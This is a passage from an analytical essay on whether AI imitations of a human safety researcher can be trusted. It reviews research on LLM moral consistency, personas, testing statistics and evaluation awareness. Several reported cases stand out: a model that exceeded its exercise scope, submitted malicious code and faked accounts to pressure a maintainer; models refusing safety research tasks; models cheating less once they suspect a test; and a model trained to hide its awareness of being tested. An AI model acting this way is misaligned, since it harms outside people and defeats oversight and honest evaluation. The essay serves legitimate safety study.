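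Their main benchmark has 1,367 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In about half of them one action is plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring him. In the rest, both actions break some common moral rule. Shaw and colleagues did not count answers. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer and calculated the marginal moral action probability:

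p(action that follows the rule) / [p(action that follows the rule) + p(action that breaks it)].

Suppose a model assigns a probability of .60 to helping the victim, .15 to ignoring him, and the remaining .25 to text that chooses neither option. The measure is .60 / (.60 + .15), or .80. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. The averages for the clear-cut dilemmas were as follows.

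| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's figure falls by nearly 30 points after an unpleasant story, which is just over 30% of its starting value. But it also falls by more than 20 points after a pleasant or neutral one. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from reading something unrelated first, and only about 9 points from the unpleasantness. That looks more like distraction than a bad mood. Qwen fits the situationist hypothesis better, since only the unpleasant stories lowered its figure.

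GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model of the four, changed very little. In clear-cut cases, its probability of choosing the wrong action rose from about 0.2% to about 1.2%, a statistically significant increase. In the ambiguous dilemmas, unpleasant stories made no significant difference compared with no story.

Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to judge other people. On 500 everyday actions, GPT-4.1's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 29% with no story, 33% after an unpleasant one and 35% after a neutral one, so the shift didn't follow the story's mood. On 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, GPT-4.1's verdicts did not change significantly from the no-story condition. Qwen blamed the author of the post 49% of the time with no story, 22% after a neutral story and 12% after an unpleasant one, a larger shift than the one the researchers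 put in their summary. Pictures had much weaker effects, at most about 2.2 points.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for some of them. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Qwen's written reasoning used the story to predict what somebody who had just had that experience would probably do, for instance because he might be in a bad mood, which is a sensible way to predict behavior but a bad way to decide what is right.

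The studies of how smells and moods affect people that inspired this experiment have often failed to replicate, but much of the writing that language models learn from presents such findings as fact. An imitation of Alice might therefore behave worse after a description of a foul smell because the model has learned to predict that people do, even if Alice would not.

### Larger models and rewritten dilemmas

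Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested four larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rewrote everyday dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict and collected 129,156 verdicts. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is hardly more than noise, because the models contradicted themselves 4% to 13% of the time on an unchanged text. Telling the same events from a different point of view reversed 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under superficial changes but flipped with the point of view.

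Suppose an imitation of Alice reviews reports of safety incidents. On these figures, a typing error would not change its verdict on an engineer, but the verdict might depend on whether the engineer or a colleague tells the story. This is partly reasonable, because people who describe their own conduct choose what to mention, and a careful reader allows for that. The reversals were also concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, where people disagree too.

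Both of those named models date from early 2025, and current ones may well be steadier. Larger models aren't reliably steadier, though. Shaw and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions within the same families and found no consistent trend, and in some families the larger version was more sensitive.

### Personality scores in different surroundings

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, tested whether a model's personality stays the same when its circumstances change. They gave four models a standard questionnaire on the Big Five traits, then gave it again after telling each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job. Scores barely varied between trials without this context, but adding it changed them, sometimes by a lot. When GPT-4o-mini was told it had been through a divorce,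 its extraversion score fell by about 10 points and its neuroticism score rose by nearly 12, on scales that run up to 60.

The largest changes came from running the model inside an agent framework, which wasn't one of the twelve conditions. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini both by itself and inside AutoGen, a framework that turns a language model into an agent. By itself, the model typically lost about 2 points of conscientiousness in a new place, but inside AutoGen it lost nearly 20. A laboratory that approved an imitation of Alice in a chat window and then deployed it as an agent might have changed the imitation more than it realized.

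They then told GPT-4o-mini to be high or low on a trait before putting it in the various places and events. It followed the instruction, but context tended to move its scores back towards the middle. The high-conscientiousness version lost about 1.6 points in new places, and the low-conscientiousness version gained about 1. After a divorce, the calm version became more neurotic and the neurotic version less so. Most of these shifts are small, and scores near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle than away from it. Still, the shifts are what one would expect if an unusual personality weakened a little in each new setting. That matters for an imitation of Alice, because her colleagues chose her for being unusual.

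The study measured only answers to questionnaires, and it is hard to say what the right answers would have been, since a person who has just been divorced should probably report feeling more anxious. Yu and colleagues say that models often react about ten times as strongly to life events as people do, but this claim deserves little weight. They took the human figures from earlier literature and describe the comparison as qualitative. Their own numbers for Claude Sonnet 4 are also hard to reconcile. They report a rise of more than 14 points in neuroticism after a divorce, yet list an average change for that event that is close to the human one.

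### What models report and what they do

Questionnaire scores would matter more if they predicted conduct. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* by comparing 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a version of Asch's conformity experiment in which a user disagrees with the model about a moral dilemma. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the only one that clearly beat chance.

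Mischel's personality coefficient of .3 is low, but for people the correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior at least tends to have the right sign. For most of these models, the questionnaire score didn't help predict behavior at all.

Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt a personality. A prompt to be agreeable greatly raised the models' scores for agreeableness but hardly affected how often they gave way to a user who disagreed with them. So if someone builds an imitation of Alice by describing her as stubborn and scrupulous, the model may call itself stubborn and scrupulous and still give way. The study is limited because it used no models that reason at length before answering, and its main test of honesty measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, which is only part of what Alice's colleagues mean when they call her honest.

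Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked statements to behaviour much more closely. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,357 realistic requests for advice, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. Ten people said which action they preferred in each case, and 25 models gave their advice. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in cases that divided the human raters, most models favoured the impulsive action more than half the time. Their advice in these cases wasn't necessarily wrong, but it contradicted their self-ratings.

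In an odder case, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked his savings or his work schedule. All ten people would have waited, but Grok 4 told him to book it. In cases where at least eight in ten people agreed, some of the strongest models still recommended the opposite 15% to 20% of the time.

### Trait-like features inside a model

If a model's own account of its traits is unreliable, researchers can examine its internal activity instead. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this with a small eight-billion-parameter model in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each Big Five trait. Both reactions in a pair were to the same situation, one typical of someone high in the trait and the other typical of someone low in it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features,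 to find features that were active for one kind of reaction and mostly inactive for the other. These features still distinguished the two kinds of reaction after the researchers reworded the pairs.

The researchers then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and reversing it lowered the share to 40%. Strengthening the neuroticism feature raised the share of neurotic choices from 21% to 44%, and reversing it lowered the share to 10%. Changing the openness feature had almost no effect, and the share of open choices stayed between 52% and 54%.

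So something in the model pushes its choices toward a trait, and the push shows up in an average over many situations. It doesn't follow that the model has global traits when nobody is steering it. Alcohol makes most people more talkative at parties, at work and on trains, but we can't tell from this whether the person who talks most at parties when sober also talks most on trains. Zhang and colleagues pooled their scores over situations, so an increase from 45% to 66% could come from a modest change everywhere or from a complete reversal in a fifth of the situations. To test consistency, they would have to measure how active the feature is in one kind of situation, without steering the model, and see whether that predicts behaviour in another kind.

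Their results also qualify Han and colleagues' pessimism about prompts. A simple instruction changed how often the model made extraverted choices, from 21% of the time when told to be introverted to 57% when told to be extraverted. But the model already made the conscientious choice 87% of the time, and telling it to be more conscientious left that almost unchanged, at 86%.

### Alice as a character

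Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a general account of what an AI assistant is. A language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to represent the people in the text, including real people, fictional characters and AIs from science fiction. Later training picks out and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, somebody who talks to an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story written by the language model.

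An imitation of Alice would then be another character produced by the same model, and the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect suggests how the model would fill in her traits. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning it, the model also began to express a desire to harm people. When they used much the same examples but had the user ask for insecure code, this wider change did not appear. Marks and colleagues explain both results by saying that training moves the Assistant towards a character who would give that answer in that context. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, unlike someone who is only following instructions to do so.

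Harman and Doris argue that people infer a whole character from one act too freely. If they are right about people, a model that fills gaps with the same kind of inference will make Alice more consistent than she is. Suppose the real Alice is honest about her expenses and evasive about missed deadlines, but her records cover only the expenses. The imitation would probably be honest about both. A laboratory might welcome that mistake, but a few lapses in her records could also make the imitation worse than Alice in areas where she is reliable.

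Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the language model has its own goals and wears the character as a mask; at the other, it is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. They argue that training will tend to reuse characters the model can already simulate, because that is a simple way to produce the required behaviour, but they think this tendency could weaken as developers do more of the later training.

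In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the unfinished words of a user tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, which the Assistant likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the version of the model from before the later training typically chose heads and tails about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had influenced the user's words, so they could presumably influence Alice's words too. The risk would be greatest where a good researcher and a good assistant behave differently, for instance when somebody has to tell a director that his favourite project is unsafe.

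The account also allows for situational changes that people don't undergo. Certain strings of near-gibberish, which researchers find by automated search, make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues compare this to altering a character by getting the author drunk. Nobody could alter the real Alice this way. Marks and colleagues also observe that fiction contains few characters who are comfortable with having many copies or with lacking a lasting memory. An imitation of Alice that knew it was an imitation would therefore have few examples of how such a person behaves.

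### Judging an act harmful and doing it

The most serious recent case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

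Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning during the task, it often concluded, for reasons that did not hold up, that the targets were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

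So the model could give the right answer to the moral question and still do the wrong thing when it had a task to finish. Similarly, when Milgram asked people to predict how they would act in his experiment, they expected to stop long before his actual participants did. Asking an imitation "What would Alice do here?" therefore tests the model's knowledge of Alice, and the imitation may answer correctly but still act differently an hour into a difficult job.

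The finding also counts against Hanson's expectation that emulated workers will be especially loyal when they suspect they are in a simulation. Mythos 5's stated reasoning, at least, was that it could harm its victims because they weren't real.

The nine runs out of 43 in which the model cheated count against the idea that copies doing identical jobs would all cheat or all refrain. All 43 were runs of one model in one evaluation, so chance or small differences between runs evidently mattered a good deal. Honest copies may therefore exist alongside dishonest ones, which is some comfort, but a few runs without cheating are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem.

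### Are models less consistent than people?

The answer depends on the kind of consistency. Large models usually repeat themselves when given the same text again. The models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave the same moral verdict 87% to 96% of the time, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model's 20 answers to the same request for advice usually agreed more than 90% of the time. Park's interviewees repeated 81% of their survey answers after two weeks. This comparison favors the models, because a model starts each run from the same state, while people have two weeks of new experiences between surveys.

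Trivial changes of circumstance seem to have little effect on large models in clear-cut cases, and their supposed effects on people have replicated poorly. On present evidence, neither models nor people are obviously steadier. To settle the question, people would need to read the same stories before facing the same dilemmas as the models, but Shaw and colleagues only compared their results with earlier experiments on people.

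Even then it would be hard to make the comparison fair. Reading about a foul smell is different from smelling one. A model also learns about its situation only from the text, where most of what comes first is there for a reason, so it isn't foolish to let the opening story influence the answer. Some sensitivity to context is also good judgement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several features that alter people's moral verdicts, including how closely the people involved are related and how directly somebody causes the harm, and many people would defend taking both into account.

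Another mistake is to compare variation between people with variation between one model's repeated answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues call models overconfident because each model, asked repeatedly, nearly always gives the same advice on questions that divide people evenly. If somebody asked Alice the same question 20 times, she would probably give the same answer nearly every time too. The result is a good reason not to use one model to stand for a population, but it doesn't give us reason to think that a model is more rigid than a person.

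The evidence is least favourable to models in long tasks with a goal, where the model has something to gain from acting badly. This matches Alfano's claim that people respond strongly to good reasons but hardly at all to trivial cues. The Mythos 5 case covers only one kind of task, and Järviniemi and colleagues chose it because something had already gone wrong, so it can't show how often models fail in such work generally.

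To be reliable, an imitation of Alice has to change in the situations where she would change and stay steady where she would, and being as consistent as a person overall doesn't guarantee this. A model that is steadier than Alice will not go quiet in front of her director when she would. A laboratory might prefer that, but it would then be trusting the model rather than Alice. If the model is less steady than she is, her good record is not a reason to trust it in situations where it would change and she wouldn't.

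## Can testing copies and controlling their surroundings solve the problem?

A laboratory that can't infer an imitation's conduct from Alice's record can test the imitation itself, with better controls than anyone could use on Alice. Darley and Batson couldn't send a seminarian who had hurried past the groaning stranger down the same path again with time to spare, because he would already know the stranger was there. The people who run an imitation can save its state, make it late for something and watch what it does. They can then restore the saved state and run the same scene with time to spare, and the imitation will have no memory of the first run.

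This is the strongest reply to the situationist, and it concedes most of what Doris claims. If Alice's character is a collection of local traits, the laboratory can map the imitation's traits before relying on any of them. Suppose the imitation stops checking its work once it is more than a certain amount of time late. A single observation could not locate that threshold, but repeated tests can if the imitation always acts the same way from the same state. Testers can make it half an hour late, then a quarter or three-quarters of an hour late depending on the result, and so on. Ten such tests narrow the range containing the threshold from an hour to less than four seconds. Doing the same for other pressures would give the laboratory a measured version of the if-then profile that Mischel and Shoda describe.

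Researchers already do something like this with language models. To study the July 2026 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues condensed the log of Mythos 5's work up to the point just before its attack, edited the condensed log, and let the model continue from there in a simulation. Even when they added up to 16 details indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

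### Shulman on testing and selecting copies

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied the idea to emulations. His main argument is economic. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly let themselves be deleted for the good of the group. Such groups would need members they could trust. Because all copies made from one saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, testers could come to understand those loyalties well by putting some of the copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the software directly. Since experience might change a copy's values, a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each one after a short period of work.

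Shulman also describes a kind of breeding, in which experimenters teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter their software, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. He thinks careful selection, testing and cultivation of early emulations may be the best way to keep later ones humane. He acknowledges that the same technique could staff an appalling and permanent totalitarian state, because it produces loyalty to whatever aims the selectors have. A laboratory that kept only the copies its managers found most loyal might well discard the one most willing to tell them that a project is unsafe.

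In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that genetic and cultural evolution has long been adapting human minds to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also argues that relying on short-lived copies of a single emulation would reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies learn on different jobs. Reduced agility and reduced innovation would both be serious problems in research.

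Selection creates a statistical problem too. Identical copies don't differ, so the selectors have to compare different originals or altered versions. Suppose they give 1,000 altered versions 300 varied tests each, and every version has a 1% chance of failing each test. About 49 will pass all 300 by luck, and the selectors might conclude that those versions are reliable. To find out, they would have to test them again in situations that weren't used to choose them.

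### What a clean record proves

The figure of 49 comes from a calculation that shows the limits of all testing of this kind. An imitation that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 independent tests. So after 300 clean tests, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests is roughly 3/n.

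A run of 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million decisions. The true number may be much lower, or zero. But the laboratory would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in a million decisions.

Those tests also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same copy may not be. Suppose an imitation always fails in 1% of situations and never fails in the others. If testers run it once in each of 300 situations picked at random, they have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they run it ten times in each of 30 situations, the chance is 26%. If they run it 300 times in one situation, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single run. An emulation that started from the same state and received exactly the same inputs might do the same thing all 300 times.

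Language models vary from run to run. Mythos 5, for example, went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. Repeating a test therefore shows how likely a failure is in that one situation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would miss. They measure the probability, however small, that each test query produces some bad behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows regularly with the number of queries, with each tenfold increase in queries multiplying its logarithm by about the same factor.

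For example, suppose the worst of 100 test situations produces a failure one time in 1,000 (10^−3), and the worst of 1,000 situations one time in 100 (10^−2). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, or to two-thirds of its size. If the pattern holds, the exponent will be 4/3 for the worst of 10,000 situations, a failure rate of about 4.6%, and 8/9 for the worst of 100,000, a rate of about 13%. A laboratory could therefore predict a serious weakness that it had never observed.

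Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. That is impressive for such rare events, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety assessment. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same pool as the real ones, which a situationist doubts.

### Failures that arrive together

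A laboratory might accept a failure rate of 1% if a second reviewer checked every decision. Suppose the imitation of Alice gives a wrong verdict in 10,000 of a million assessments. If the second reviewer errs equally often and independently, both will be wrong in only about 100 of them, but if it is another copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, both will be wrong in all 10,000. Even a correlation of .1 between their mistakes would leave both wrong in about 1,090.

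An average failure rate does not show whether mistakes are clustered in time. If 10,000 mistakes are scattered over several years, people can notice the first few and correct the procedure. But if a new type of AI system triggers the same mistake in every copy, all the mistakes may occur in one afternoon.

Copying several different people should help if the imitations are emulations. It would help much less with predictive imitations built on the same language model, because the digital twins in the survey studies resembled each other and the blank model more than they should have. Digital twins of ten researchers might share most of their blind spots, and their agreement would look like that of ten independent people.

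### Choosing the situation

Situationism also suggests arranging the imitation's circumstances. Doris advises people to avoid tempting situations, and the imitation's operators could do this on its behalf. They could give it plenty of time, pay nothing extra for a finished assessment and include a colleague who is free to disagree.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines testing and retesting an emulation from the same starting point and then confining it to very careful roles. She compares the arrangement to the Panopticon, a prison in which a hidden guard can watch any cell, and says that such a structure can make behaviour "predictable in a way the individuals aren't", a claim very close to situationism.

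Wei Dai suggested a gentler version in 2018. He thinks an idealized human can be safer than an actual one. His example is an emulation living with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, which would shield her from sudden changes of circumstance and from powerful manipulators outside. Wentworth's research-friendly environment is similar, but Dai's is meant to protect the person's judgement and values. An AI, not the emulated person, would do the daily work, and its ultimate goal would be to act on whatever a group of such people would conclude after long reflection. Because simulating all that reflection is impractical, the AI would learn from actual humans in the meantime. If those humans became corrupted, it might later grow capable enough to stop depending on them and work out its goals directly.

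One commenter replied that in many circumstances they would trust people facing a situation more than sheltered people reasoning about it from afar. Their example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. The commenter added that the real world would be a distributional shift for anybody used to the shelter. Dai answered that the sheltered people could seek out any experience they needed once they had found a safe way to have it, whereas people outside have to deal with strange things before they are ready. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the objection, but had also remarked that an idealized person might choose not to be waterboarded even if the experience was important for deciding well.

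Another commenter pointed out that the people in the shelter behave better only because of where they live, and that outside it they would be as vulnerable as anyone else. Merritt would presumably agree. The shelter therefore has to last as long as the work does.

Dai's answer is convincing for slow questions about values. It is less convincing for a researcher who has to judge a new AI system, because she has to study evidence that the system may have largely produced. If the laboratory filters what she reads, somebody else has to decide what is safe for her to see, and may remove the detail that would have alarmed her.

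How much a laboratory loses by sheltering the imitation also depends on which cases it keeps out. Suppose the imitation makes a million decisions, and 99% are of kinds it has handled without a failure in 3,000 varied tests, so that it fails in at most 0.1% of them. The other 1% are unfamiliar, and it fails in a fifth of those. It then fails in at most 990 familiar decisions and about 2,000 unfamiliar ones. Ten times as much testing of the familiar kinds would lower the total by at most about 890, but turning away every unfamiliar case would remove all 2,000 failures. In D'Cruz's terms, the laboratory would then only s-trust the imitation and hedge against everything else.

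That policy is sensible as long as the laboratory can recognize an unfamiliar case and can do without the imitation's answer. In safety research the laboratory often needs the answer, because the assessments people most want are of systems unlike any before. If Soares is right that research good enough to matter keeps putting the researcher in new situations, an imitation restricted to familiar ones would be safe mainly for work that other people could have done.

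### Features that nobody thinks to vary

Testing copies and controlling their surroundings both require knowing which features of a situation matter. If testers list 20 features that can each be present or absent, such as a deadline or a dissenting colleague, there are 1,048,576 combinations. They can still cover every pair of features, because 190 pairs with four combinations each make only 760. But they can't deliberately vary a twenty-first feature that has not occurred to them. Psychiatrists badly misjudged how people would react to a situation that Milgram had described to them in full. And in Yu and colleagues' study, the agent framework that altered personality scores the most was not on the researchers' list of conditions.

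Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give a practical example of mapping how models behave across situations. They tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the kind of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do safety research tasks. An imitation of a safety researcher built on one of those models might also refuse the work, and a laboratory that tested only for dishonesty could miss this.

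Testers can reduce the problem by drawing cases from real work instead of from a list, because real cases include features that nobody has identified. They could save the imitation's state partway through an assignment and rerun it with one detail changed. This works well for the kinds of assignment the imitation already has, but it can't supply cases from kinds it will get later.

### Tests that the imitation recognizes

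A test is itself a situation, and an honest person may be a little more honest when she knows that someone is testing her honesty. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarizes findings from that year, including that a Claude model often recognized tests of its alignment and understood their purpose. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

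Models don't always behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and the models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated aim was right or wrong.

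A small experiment by a forum writer had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an obvious opportunity to cheat in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The writer calls the result very tentative. It may also fit OpenAI's findings, because the added sentence revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

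Laboratories have trouble telling when a model is aware that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models mentioned such awareness extremely rarely in its tests, but a model that doesn't mention it may still be aware. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison by UK AISI of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older one 12.5%, yet the newer model brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for the older. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning the subject in its reasoning. They tried several methods of predicting the symbol from the model's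 internal activity, and none was reliable.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Järviniemi and colleagues met the same difficulty. Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5 did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test.

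So 300 clean tests of an imitation of Alice may put an upper limit only on how often it fails when it suspects a test. Suspicion does not always improve conduct, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. The laboratory needs some tests that the imitation mistakes for real work. Souly and colleagues came close to this, because none of the models they tested could reliably tell their scenarios from real use. Whether testers can keep doing this as models improve is an open question.

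An emulation might be harder to fool. Alice would remember agreeing to the scan and would know that her employers could stage anything around her. She might spend her working life suspecting a test, and that suspicion would itself be a new circumstance.

### Emulations and predictive imitations compared

| | Emulation | Predictive imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning from one state | Possibly identical conduct every time | The same text in, with varying conduct |
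| What tests reveal | Alice's dispositions, plus any copying errors | Mostly how the underlying model behaves as "Alice" |
| What a familiar setting requires | A convincing body, office and company | Control of the text and tools the model receives |
| Evidence from inside | Brain activity that nobody can yet read for loyalty | Written reasoning and internal features, both unreliable |
| How long the results stay valid | As long as operators restore the same saved state | Until the developer changes the model or its software |

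Testing would be most useful for an emulation of Alice. The tests would reveal local traits that she didn't know she had. Because these traits would belong to the person her colleagues had vetted, her record and the test results would support each other.

But the tests would be expensive. At the sceptical memo's rates for early emulations, 300 one-hour tests would cost $6 million to $24 million, and three million such tests would cost $60 billion to $240 billion. The tests might also be morally wrong, since they would involve tempting, frightening and deleting what may be a person thousands of times over. Salamon allows that moral objections might prevent such testing, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that some digital minds could have stronger claims on resources than any human.

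A predictive imitation takes far fewer resources to test, and its surroundings are easier to control because they consist of text and tools. Operators can send it the same instructions in the same software every time. On a long task, however, much of that text is the model's own earlier output. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 described its target as simulated more often the further it got into the task, although the evidence didn't support this. Shulman's remedy of frequent restarts should help here too, but each restart loses whatever the imitation has worked out since the last one.

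Current twins capture so little of the individual that a laboratory could learn nearly as much by testing the same model under another name. The laboratory would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model.
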